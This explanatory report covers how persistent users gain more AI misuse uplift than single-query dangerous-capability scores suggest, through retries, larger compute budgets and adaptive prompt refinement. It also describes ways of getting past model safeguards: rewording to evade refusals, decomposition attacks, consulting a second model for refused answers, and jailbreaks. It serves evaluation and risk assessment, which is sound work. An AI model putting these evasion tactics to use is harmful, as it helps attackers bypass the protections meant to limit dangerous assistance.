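# How repeated attempts, task splitting and human persistence add to AI misuse uplift beyond single-query test scores

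## What does a single-query score measure, and what does it leave out?

Before releasing a new large language model, AI developers test whether it could help someone cause serious harm, for example by attacking computer networks or producing a biological weapon. They use the results of these tests, called dangerous-capability evaluations, to decide which protections the model needs. Government institutes and outside firms run similar tests. Many of these tests give the model one attempt at each task, with a fixed limit on computing. A person trying to misuse the model would not be bound by these limits and could try again for weeks, learn from failures, break the work into pieces and consult several models. Researchers disagree about how much more help such a person could get than a test score suggests.

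### From a set of tasks to one percentage

A single-query score is the share of a test's tasks that a model completes when it gets one attempt at each under fixed limits. The tasks may be exam questions or practical jobs, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software. An attempt is either one prompt that calls for one answer or one agent run, in which the model works in a loop with tools such as a web browser until it submits something. A cap on computing ends the attempt if the model has not finished. The evaluator then grades the result using an answer key, a program that checks whether the submitted code works, or a second language model with a marking scheme.

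OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, reports several single-query scores. One comes from 322 questions that the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio supplied about failed virology experiments. Each question describes a laboratory problem and lists four to ten statements, and the model earns credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. The 36 virologists SecureBio recruited averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set its warning threshold at 31%, roughly the level of an expert at the 80th percentile, and Astra scored 55.78%. The model therefore beats most virologists at this kind of question, but the test did not include carrying out experiments or having novices try to use the answers.

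Evaluators often run each task several times, but repetition alone does not make the score a measure of persistence. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that test AI, recommends repeated trials mainly to reduce statistical noise. If a model solves a task once in five tries, its average score on that task is one fifth, but an attacker who can recognise the one good answer has solved the task. The guidance warns that the choice between an average and pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, changes what the test measures. OpenAI already gives credit for the best results across five attempts in one of its cybersecurity tests.

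The score also depends on elicitation, the effort put into getting a model to show what it can do through prompts, tools, time and retries. Too little elicitation hides some of the model's abilities, but too much on the same questions produces prompts that work only on those questions. The network therefore advises evaluators to tune their prompts on one group of tasks and report results on another. An attacker who cares about only one task can ignore this advice, because a prompt that works only on that task is good enough. OpenAI describes its evaluations as "a lower bound on potential capabilities", since better prompting, further training or longer runs could bring out more.

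### Inability and refusal

A model can fail a task because it lacks the knowledge or skill, or because it reaches its computing limit before it finishes. A model that could have answered may also refuse, because developers train models to turn down harmful requests. If the grader only marks answers right or wrong, all of these failures score zero.

How refusals are scored can decide whether a model passes a threshold. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions on hands-on biological knowledge and reported a score of 63.33%, below the expert threshold of 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal and every deliberately incomplete answer as a success, the score rose to 90.00%. Astra therefore gave 38 correct answers, 16 refused or incomplete ones and 6 wrong ones. SecureBio excludes refused questions in its own tests of Astra, which here would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. OpenAI reports that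 Astra exceeded the threshold on three of its four tests of this kind, but that count depends on OpenAI's adjustment for refusals and incomplete answers.

The adjusted figure is an upper bound only with respect to refusals, because it counts every refused question as one the model would have answered correctly. It still counts the six errors as wrong, though a better prompt or a second try might have corrected some of them.

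Another way to separate the two failures is to test a "helpful-only" model, one without the training that produces refusals. Anthropic did this for several biological tests of its Claude Mythos 5.1 model in 2026 because refusals had lowered the scores, though even the helpful-only version occasionally refused. According to *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), dangerous-capability evaluations typically assume an attacker who queries a model directly with its safeguards removed, or who has a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around them). That is a sensible way to measure ability, but it doesn't show how hard it would be to get the same answers from the publicly available model.

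Persistence can help overcome both refusal and inability, but in different ways. Rewording a request may get past a refusal without any change in what the model knows, which is why *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) treats the refusal of one prompt as incomplete evidence about capability. OpenAI tests for this with automated attackers that adapt to the model's replies. When an attacker gets n attempts, Astra passes only if it withholds unsafe help in all of them, so its pass rate can only stay level or fall as n grows. Inability is harder to overcome, and although more time or better tools may be enough, in some cases nothing will be.

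### Why a score is not uplift

Uplift is how much better a person does with a given AI model than with the next best resources, such as the internet or weaker models. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares several definitions of the term and finds that they conflict. The research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the definition used by Britain's AI Security Institute concerns bad actors and harmful tasks. OpenAI has used the term for improvement from one model version to the next, which need not involve a person.

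A measurement of uplift in the sense used here needs people, and it needs to know what they could have done anyway. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose at least three conditions: people working with ordinary tools such as search engines, the model working alone, and people working with the model. They express uplift as a ratio,

U = HAI / H,

where HAI is the performance of people with the model and H is their performance without it. A value of 1 means that the model made no difference. The score of the model working alone does not enter the formula. Vaccaro and colleagues want it measured for another purpose, to tell whether the person contributed anything or merely passed on the model's output.

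Suppose a chatbot correctly answers 80% of the questions in a radio-repair quiz. That score is the same whoever uses the chatbot, but U depends on the user. A hobbyist with ten broken radios fixes four over several weekends using manuals and internet forums, and would have fixed six with the chatbot as well, so U is 6/4, or 1.5. A retired repairer fixes nine with or without the chatbot, so U is 1. A beginner fixes none alone and two with help, so U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues interpret an infinite value as a sign that someone has gained a new ability.

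Because U is a ratio, a rise in the success rate from 1% to 5% gives the same value as a rise from 20% to 100%, although the second adds far more successes. Readers therefore also need the underlying success rates to estimate how often people will succeed.

An uplift figure depends as much on the choice of comparison as on the formula. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compared people using two generations of Anthropic's models on the harmless task of making an AI training program run faster. People with the newer Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. That figure measures what the newer model added for people who already had the older one, not what it would add for people who had no AI.

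### What persistence adds, and what poor use takes away

A determined user can depart from the single-query test in four ways. The simplest is to make more attempts and keep whatever works. On Saturday, the hobbyist replaces a part based on the chatbot's diagnosis, finds the radio still silent, and asks again on Sunday. The radio acts as a verifier, a check that shows the user whether an attempt has worked.

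The user can also use more computing on each attempt by letting the model read and write more before it answers. The hobbyist might supply the whole service manual and let the model work through the circuit, rather than ask for a quick guess. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found that allowing more computing per attempt raised scores substantially on several tests, including some in cybersecurity and mathematics.

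Splitting a task means asking about its parts separately and combining the answers. The hobbyist asks one day how to read a circuit diagram and another day how to solder, without asking the chatbot to plan the whole repair. Researchers call task splitting a decomposition attack when the goal is harmful but each part looks harmless.

Finally, the user can combine models, since a second one may provide information the first lacks, catch its mistakes, or answer questions it refuses. The hobbyist shows one chatbot's diagnosis to another and looks more closely at the points where their answers differ.

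Poor use of the model can offset these gains. A person may ask the wrong question, reject a right answer or accept a wrong one. The hobbyist, for example, might describe a hum as a crackle, get good advice for a different fault and throw away a working part. Anthropic observed that when experts and non-experts tried Mythos 5.1 on biological problems, users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while those who did not carried the errors forward. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which models working alone often outscored the novices using them. So a single-query score can be a lower bound on what the model can do without being a lower bound on what a given person will achieve with it.

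### Do the scores understate or overstate the risk?

On one view, single-query scores understate the risk because attackers persist. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI Security Institute, liken testing a model with a small computing budget and a single submission to examining a human expert under severe time pressure. They also found that newer models gain more from large budgets, so a test with fixed limits may understate their abilities by more with each generation. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that automated tests in general are broad and easy to reproduce but model the back-and-forth of real misuse poorly. A score also counts failures and successes alike, whereas an attacker who loses little by failing may need only one success.

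Others hold that the scores overstate the risk, because real people use models badly and real tasks need more than answers. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* cites earlier research objecting that capability tests leave out what an attack costs, what else stands in the way and whether it could be carried out at scale. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, defines them as the potential for harm and notes that actual harm also depends on the user's intent, the setting and any filter on the model's output. A score can also overstate a model's ability. Astra got full marks on a test of exploiting known software flaws, but OpenAI suspects that some of those flaws were in the model's training data.

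Zhang and colleagues allow for error in both directions, which seems the right starting point. Much depends on whether information is what the attacker lacks. In biology, people who argue that it isn't usually point to tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people acquire only by doing the work. Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four others at SecureBio reply in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026) that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so an attacker's inexperience is a weak defence.

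In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez et al. (2026) re-examined the transcripts of a 2025 laboratory trial in which access to models had not given novices the expected advantage. They accept that written instructions alone are of limited help to a beginner, but they found that the models had frequently given wrong advice, so missing hand skills were not the only obstacle. This is evidence against treating the test scores of 2025 as proof of practical help. The trial is also a poor guide to later models, because the same analysis found their advice to be more accurate.

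The two camps also often describe different users. Trials with volunteers mostly report averages, and an average novice may well get less out of a model than its score implies. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that research on misuse should look at the worst case, the determined user who gains the most. Such a user may do better than the score on a task with a reliable verifier, which lets them recognize every failed attempt, but not on a task where wrong answers look just like right ones.

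## How much does trying again raise the chance of success?

How much a determined user gains from retrying depends on how likely a single attempt is to work. That chance can differ greatly between tasks in the same test, so a model's average score is a poor guide to the chance on any one task.

### From one attempt to many

Suppose that a model has a probability p of completing a task in one attempt, and that attempts are independent, so a failure makes the next attempt neither more nor less likely to work. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p)², and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case at least one attempt works, so

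pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 10%, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success and fifty give 99.5%. A user needs about 0.7/p attempts for a 50% chance and about 3/p for a 95% chance. When p is 1%, that means 69 attempts for a 50% chance and 299 for a 95% chance.

It is fair to assume that attempts are independent when someone sends the same prompt in a series of fresh conversations, because a language model chooses its words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) found that the best temperature for one of its models was 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. More varied answers are worse on average, but at least one of a hundred is more likely to be right. An evaluator who measures p at the best temperature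 for a single attempt will therefore underestimate the chance of success a persistent user could reach.

### How evaluators estimate pass@k

Evaluators do not know p, so they have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of attempts. The obvious method is to make k attempts at each task and record whether any of them worked. That produces a single yes or no per task, and the result can change a lot from one run of the test to the next. Chen and colleagues instead make a larger number of attempts n, count the c attempts that worked, and calculate

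pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the probability that k attempts, picked at random from the n without putting any back, would all be failures. The evaluator repeats the calculation for each task and averages the results. If a model makes ten attempts at a task and one works, a random five of the ten include the success half of the time, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%.

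Chen and colleagues showed that putting the measured success rate into the first formula gives too low a figure on average, and that some of the gap remains even when n is more than five times k. With the measured rate here, one in ten, this shortcut gives 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. The bias arises because the curve (1 − p)^k is steepest when p is small. Measuring p a little too low therefore raises the calculated chance of failure more than measuring it too high by the same amount lowers it, so the errors do not cancel. The formula with C(n, k) avoids this bias because its average over many repetitions of the test is exactly 1 − (1 − p)^k.

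The estimator needs independent attempts, and n should be reasonably large compared with k. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluators who set n to the number of checks a single program has to pass instead of the number of attempts. A program that passes nine of ten checks is one failed attempt, but they count it as nine successes.

Chen and colleagues applied their method to Codex, an early OpenAI model trained on public computer code, using 164 short programming problems with automatic tests. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. The problems varied greatly in difficulty. Among the paper's three printed examples, a single attempt had a 90% chance of solving the first, 17% the second and 0.5% the third. By the formula, a hundred attempts make success on the second practically certain but raise the chance on the third only to 39%.

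### Why the average score misleads

If half the tasks in a test have a p of 10% and the other half have a p of zero because the model lacks knowledge they require, the single-query score is 5%. Fifty attempts per task would solve nearly every task in the first half and none in the second, or about 50% of the test. Applying the formula to the 5% score alone would wrongly predict 92%.

The same 5% success rate could also arise if the model always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others, in which case retrying would add nothing.

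| Attempts per task | Every task has p = 5% | Half the tasks have p = 10%, half have p = 0 | One task in 20 has p = 100%, the rest have p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% | 5% |
| 50 | 92% | 50% | 5% |

Putting the average score into the formula gives the highest success rate that independent retries could reach. If tasks vary in difficulty, the true rate is lower, because extra attempts add little on tasks that are already nearly certain to succeed or that can't be solved. But an attacker usually has one goal, so the average matters little to them. In the two-group test, their task is either one that fifty attempts will almost surely solve or one that no number of attempts will. Success rates for each task would therefore be much more informative than the average.

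Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a real test. The research organisation ran OpenAI's GPT-5 model 32 times on 290 hard mathematics problems. A single run solved 29% of them on average, and the 32 runs together solved 46%. If each run had had an independent 29% chance of solving each problem, ten runs would have been enough to solve about 97%. Each doubling of the number of runs also added less than the one before. Going from one run to two added 5.4 percentage points, and going from 16 to 32 added 1.5.

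Epoch AI then picked ten of the problems that GPT-5 had never solved and tried each one another hundred times, without success. After 132 failures in a row, p could still be as high as about 2%. Epoch AI gives the example of a ten-step problem where the model gets each step right half of the time. The chance of getting all ten right is 1 in 1,024, so an even chance of success takes about 709 attempts, and 132 attempts would find the answer only about 12% of the time.

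Whether p is near zero for a given problem also depends on the model and its tools. ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web, solved 14 problems that no other model in Epoch AI's collection had solved. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, a later model, GPT-5.4 Pro, solved a problem from the test's hardest tier that no model had solved before. It had apparently found a 2011 paper, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work.

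### Why success across a test often follows a power law

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad study of retrying, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. Its models are now long out of date, but the patterns it found shaped later work. On a set of real bug reports from open-source software, the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best system of the time fixed 43% with one attempt. With the same tools, five attempts by the DeepSeek model fixed more of the bugs than one attempt by either GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at less than a third of the price.

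Brown and colleagues found that the share of problems solved, c, often followed the curve

c ≈ exp(a·k^b),

with a and b both negative. This means that −log c shrinks as a power law: every tenfold increase in attempts multiplies it by the same factor. Once most of the problems are solved, −log c is nearly equal to the share still unsolved.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, pointed out that this power law is puzzling. Each further attempt at a single task multiplies the chance of having failed so far by 1 − p, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, so that chance of failure should shrink exponentially, much faster than a power law. They checked 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful prompts and found the exponential pattern in each one, with the power law appearing only in the average.

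The unsolved share of a test falls slowly because of the hardest tasks. Suppose p, the chance of solving a task in one attempt, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the test. The average share still unsolved after k attempts is then the integral of (1 − p)^k from 0 to 1, which equals 1/(k + 1). After 9 attempts 10% of the tasks remain, after 99 attempts 1%, and after 999 attempts 0.1%. For a single task with a p of 50%, the chance of remaining unsolved falls to about 0.1% after only ten attempts. On the full test, the easy tasks are solved early, and after k attempts most of those remaining have a p of around 1/k or less. Solving most of these takes roughly ten times as many attempts, and the tasks left after that are harder still.

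Tests differ in how many very hard tasks they contain. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that if the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1), where b is now a positive number, the unsolved share eventually falls in proportion to k^(−b). They also proved the converse, that if the unsolved share falls this way, the density of tasks near p = 0 must have this form. The evenly spread test has b = 1. A test with b = 0.5 has more very hard tasks, and making ten times as many attempts divides its unsolved share by only about 3.2.

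Some tests do not follow a power law. When researchers tried to get past the refusals of Meta's Llama 3 8B model, every prompt worked within the permitted number of attempts. There were no very hard prompts to slow the average down, so success rose faster than a power law predicts. In the two-group test, by contrast, success stops rising at 50%.

This makes it risky to extend a curve from a few attempts to many. Chen and colleagues' estimator works only up to the number of attempts the evaluator has made, so it cannot extend the curve. The usual method is to fit a power law to the first part of the curve. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) shows that this method has several faults. The points on the curve all come from the same attempts, so their errors are correlated. A trend that dominates over the first few attempts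 may also give way to a slower one later.

They instead estimate how p varies across the test. They fit a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, to the number of successes and failures on each task, and calculate pass@k from the fitted curve. They also devote more of their attempts to the tasks that look hardest, since those determine pass@k when k is large. Their forecasts were closer than those of the earlier methods to the results of 10,000 actual attempts per problem. But the method assumes that every task has some chance of success, however small, so in the two-group test its forecast would eventually rise above the true figure, which stays at 50%.

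### Two conditions for gaining from retries

A high pass@k helps a user only if they have some way to tell which attempt worked, and only if earlier failures have not prevented further attempts.

The first condition requires a verifier. An improved version of Codex solved 37.7% of its problems with one attempt, and 77.5% when automatic tests picked out a working program from a hundred attempts. Most of that gain disappeared without the tests. When Chen and colleagues let the model submit only the attempt, out of the hundred, to which it had assigned the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%.

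Brown and colleagues found an even wider gap on mathematics problems for which they had no automatic checker. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one right answer from 82.9% to 98.44%. They tried to pick out the right answers by majority vote, which misses a correct answer that appears only once in a thousand attempts, and with a second model that scored each answer. The largest improvement from either method over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

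Many verifiers lie between these extremes. Suppose one attempt in a hundred is right, and a check accepts every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Only about 17% of the accepted answers are then right (0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05)), and further attempts produce more accepted answers without raising that percentage. Even software tests can be wrong. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the bug reports came with tests that could give different results for the same program. Of the 122 programming contest problems they examined, 35 had tests that rejected solutions listed as correct.

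The second condition is that the task is resettable. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to computer security. Someone studying a program on their own computer can restore it to its original state after every failure. A login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords doesn't allow this, because each wrong password brings the lockout closer.

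A software puzzle usually meets both conditions. If an attempt takes a minute and has a 1% chance of working, a thousand attempts take 17 hours and are almost certain to include a success, which the solver can recognize at once. A cheesemaker trying to reproduce a lost recipe, by contrast, has to ripen each trial cheese for three weeks. With the same 1% chance per trial, 17 trials in a row fill a year and give a 16% chance of success. The cheesemaker can ripen several cheeses side by side, but then can't use the result of one to improve the others. And if a cheese turns out bitter, the cheesemaker can't tell from that whether the recipe, the milk or the technique was at fault.

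A chatbot could write a thousand cheese recipes in an afternoon, but they would not help much, because the only reliable way to choose between them is to make the cheese. Laboratory work similarly limits the number of attempts. A high pass@k on written questions about a physical task therefore shows that the model's replies probably include a right answer, but not that the user could find it.

A user can see immediately whether the model has refused and, if it has, start a new conversation. But getting past a refusal may not make it any easier to tell whether the answer is correct.

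### When an attacker learns from failure

The formula also assumes that the user learns nothing between attempts. Wei and colleagues, most of them at Princeton University, measured how much an attacker could gain by learning between attempts. They used capture-the-flag tasks, which are security puzzles in which the solver must find a hidden piece of text called a flag. The flag is a nearly perfect verifier because the solver either has it or does not.

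Their agent ran on Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight model that anyone can download and modify. Most of the experiments used puzzles from a competition for high-school students. After removing ten that could not be solved, the researchers used 54 to improve the agent and 36 to test it. They allowed the attacker no help from a stronger model or a human expert, and no hints beyond whether an attempt had worked. The attacker could improve the agent in five ways.

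| Way to improve the agent | What changes | What Wei and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | The number of independent attempts | Success rose, with shrinking gains |
| More rounds of interaction | The number of steps allowed in one attempt | Success rose at first, but the agent sometimes got stuck repeating a command |
| Prompt refinement | The instructions, which the model rewrites after each failure | The largest improvement |
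| Self-training | The model itself, through further training on its own successful attempts | Success rose, but too much training made the attempts less varied |
| Workflow refinement | How the agent plans its work and uses its tools | Better workflows emerged, but the search was unreliable |

The unmodified agent solved 58% of the test tasks on average in a single attempt of up to 20 steps. Wei and colleagues then gave the attacker a budget of eight hours on one H100 (a powerful chip for running AI models), costing less than $36 in total. The best method raised the success rate by more than 40% in relative terms, from 58% to above 81%. Part of that gain comes from having more tries, because the original agent made one attempt and the improved agent made many.

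With the same budget, the attacker solved more tasks by refining the prompt than by making independent attempts, even though refinement allowed fewer tries. The budget allowed up to 33 independent attempts of 20 steps each, but only five of 50 steps. It allowed up to 15 rounds of refinement, in which the same model read the record of the latest failure and rewrote the instructions for the next attempt.

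This result shows that even pass@k underestimates what a persistent attacker can do. Pass@33 accounts for someone who makes the same request 33 times, but not for someone who reads the failures and changes the request. Because refined attempts depend on one another, neither the formula nor the estimator applies to them, so Wei and colleagues had to count directly how many tasks the agent solved within k rounds. Britain's AI Security Institute has examined a related question by letting models resubmit their answers.

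An attacker who gets only one real attempt loses most of these advantages, because resampling and prompt refinement require a fresh start after each failure. The attacker can still allow the agent more steps, although this stopped helping at around 40, or improve it beforehand on practice tasks. Self-training on those tasks and then running the final test took 7.1 of the eight hours. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend separate risk assessments for tasks that an attacker can and cannot reset. They also want evaluators to keep raising the number of attempts and steps until scores stop improving, and to publish evidence of this plateau.

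Wei's *The “Bubble” of Risk* describes the result as a bubble around a model, whose size depends on how much an attacker can change. The size measured here should not be applied to other models, because the model tested is now old, the puzzles were meant for teenagers, and with 36 test tasks, a single task shifts the score by nearly three percentage points. A current model might solve most of these puzzles at the first attempt, leaving little for retries to add. On harder tasks, the gain could be larger, or it could be zero if the model lacks a necessary skill. The advantage of refinement over resampling is more likely to last, because it depends on the model being able to make some use of its own failures.

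### Forecasting outputs too rare to see in a test

Retries also matter when each attempt has a tiny chance of success. If a model gives a harmful answer once in a million queries, a test with a thousand queries will almost certainly miss it, but a million queries have a 63% chance of producing it at least once. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that direct testing cannot precisely estimate the probability of such rare behaviour.

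*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate these risks from a much smaller test. The researchers, most of whom worked at Anthropic, measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it would show the unwanted behaviour, instead of recording only whether the behaviour appeared. A query that has failed every time so far may still have a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the behaviour, which a record of failures would not show.

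The risk comes mainly from the few queries with the highest probabilities. To predict how high these will be in a larger set, Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. Their method has five steps:

1. Collect a test set of queries from the same source as the later queries, and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
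2. Convert each probability into a score, s = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, calculate S, the share of test queries that score higher, and fit the straight line log S = a·s + b. The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores.
4. To forecast the top query among n, set S to 1/n and solve for the score: s = −(log n + b)/a.
5. Convert the score back into a probability: p = exp(−exp(−s)).

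The straight line in step 3 is an assumption. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, for which the line is approximately straight. If the line is straight, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor.

Suppose a bank wants to know how often its chatbot might answer customers in verse. Among 100 queries, the one most likely to produce verse does so once in 10,000 replies. Among 1,000 queries, the top one does so once in 1,000. If p is the top query's probability of producing verse, the tenfold increase in queries multiplied −log₁₀ p by 0.75, from 4 to 3. Another tenfold increase should bring it to 2.25, and one more to about 1.69. These values correspond to forecast probabilities of about 0.6% for the top query among 10,000 and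 about 2% for the top query among 100,000.

For their misuse experiments, Jones and colleagues had a model without refusal training write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous substances. They used small samples of these queries to forecast the results for larger samples. Their forecasts of the highest probability among 90,000 queries, based on only 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of the misuse cases. Across all the sample sizes and models they tried, the figure was 72%.

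The remaining forecasts could be badly wrong. Over all settings, the average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which assumed that the scores followed a bell curve, was off by a factor of about 250. Underestimates are more dangerous for safety purposes, and the simpler method underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

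A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten still leaves considerable uncertainty about how many attempts an attacker needs. If the forecast chance of success is 1% per attempt, the attacker should need 69 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. If the true chance is 10%, seven attempts are enough, and if it is 0.1%, the attacker needs about 690.

Most of the experiments also measured only the probability that the model would produce one particular sentence or keyword, which is narrower than a useful answer. Jones and colleagues chose this measure because they could calculate it without generating thousands of replies. In a smaller experiment, they sampled complete replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether a relevant keyword appeared anywhere in them. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the best query would work on more than half of the attempts.

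Jones and colleagues also calculated the chance that at least one of n different queries would produce the behaviour when each got a single reply. This is the original formula with a separate p for every attempt:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

The chance of success over many attempts can be high even if no single query works reliably. A developer who blocks the few most successful prompts may therefore leave much of the risk spread over thousands of others that each work very rarely.

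Later work keeps the same basic approach. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates each query's risk with a different method, then applies extreme value theory to forecast the worst one. Its data consist of 309 requests, each worded 25 ways, and it uses 30% of the resulting queries to make forecasts about the other 70%.

All of these forecasts depend on the later queries resembling the tested ones. Jones and colleagues assume an attacker who does not adapt, and who in effect draws prompts at random from a fixed set without reading the replies. That may reasonably describe a large crowd of users or a program working through a list, but it does not describe the attacker in Wei and colleagues' experiment, who rewrote the instructions after every failure. An attacker who has the same prompts and also learns from the replies can do at least as well as random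 drawing, and probably better, so the forecast is likely to be too low for that attacker.

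## What do tests with a fixed computing budget miss?

A persistent user can pay for longer attempts as well as for more of them. Most tests rule this out by limiting each attempt.

### Why evaluators limit each attempt

Some tests cap the number of tokens, the short pieces into which a model divides text, that a model may read and write during a task. An agent rereads the record of its work at every step, and the rereading counts towards this token budget, so a long run can use millions of tokens. Other tests limit the time, the money or the number of turns. In each turn, the model takes an action and sees the result.

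Fixed computing budgets keep tests affordable and let evaluators compare models on equal terms. Until recently, they seemed to do little harm. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that older models lost track of long tasks or failed to recover from mistakes, so a larger budget usually made a failure more expensive without preventing it. AISI and the security firm Irregular found that this changed around November 2025, and that newer models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget on security tasks.

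AISI still caps each task at a low 2.5 million tokens when it tracks progress over time. It acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that the cap understates what models can do. Without the cap, though, the best models complete so many of the tasks that AISI cannot calculate how long a task has to be before they start to fail.

Readers of a test result often can't tell which limits applied. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources that reported scores on the tests they studied, including developers' safety documents and public leaderboards. Of these, 42 did not state a token limit and 28 did not state how many answers the model could submit.

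### Why the longest tasks fail first

Suppose a model needs 100,000 tokens to translate a leaflet, a million to translate a report and ten million to translate a novel. Under a cap of two million tokens, it completes two of the three tasks. It would get the same score if it couldn't translate novels at all.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* presents evidence that real tasks behave in this way. For 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own security puzzles, AISI compared the time a skilled person would need with the fewest tokens any model had used to succeed. The relationship was roughly

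tokens ∝ (human time)^β,

with β between 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore costs a model five to ten times as many tokens. Because AISI took the cheapest success on each task, it attributes the pattern to the amount of work involved and not just to wasteful runs.

AISI also gives a rule of thumb that a task needs thousands of tokens if it takes a person a minute, millions if it takes an hour and billions if it takes a week. Taken literally, these figures rise faster than the formula allows. A 40-hour week is 2,400 minutes, so even with β at 1.0, going from a minute to a week should multiply the tokens needed by 2,400, but the rule of thumb multiplies them by a million. Individual tasks also vary widely around the trend, and newer models can need far fewer tokens. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, was given only 2.5 million tokens and solved,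 on every attempt, six AISI security puzzles that would take an expert eight hours or more.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time under the same cap. When AISI removed the cap, it solved the sixth every time as well. The budget alone caused that failure, and a reader could not have learned that from a single score.

### From one score to a capability curve

McFadyen and colleagues recommend replacing the single score with a capability curve, which plots success against the budget allowed. They gave each model a large budget, recorded how many tokens it had used when it first got a task right, and calculated

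S(t) = runs that had succeeded by t tokens / all runs.

One set of long runs also gives the score at every smaller budget. If the score is still rising when the test ends, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

The main experiment covered five tests and six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026. Adding earlier AISI results from two security tests brought the total to seven tests and 12 models. Newer models have since overtaken all 12.

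The researchers changed the usual procedure in three simple ways. They raised the budget to 5 to 30 million tokens, or up to 100 million in the security tests. They had the model summarise its earlier work whenever the record grew too long to handle. They also let it submit up to 999 answers, although a run ended early if the model kept repeating itself.

In the main experiment, each model did ten runs of every task. In five runs, it received feedback after each submission on whether the answer was right, and in the other five it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved. The researchers left out the multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert academic knowledge, because a model told its answer was wrong could try each remaining option in turn.

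| Test | Usual budget and budget in the study (tokens) | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from resubmitting without feedback | Gain from resubmitting with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 | 8.4 | 12.4 |
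| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 | 12.7 | 15.7 |

All gains are averages over the six models, in points out of 100. The resubmission columns compare the first answer with the best result after any number of answers. These gains can't be added to those in the budget column, because later answers also use tokens.

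The two gains of about 12 points are uncertain. McFadyen and colleagues report margins of ±11.0 points for FrontierMath and ±10.4 for Humanity's Last Exam. The FrontierMath figure comes from 12 problems, so one problem changes the score by more than eight points.

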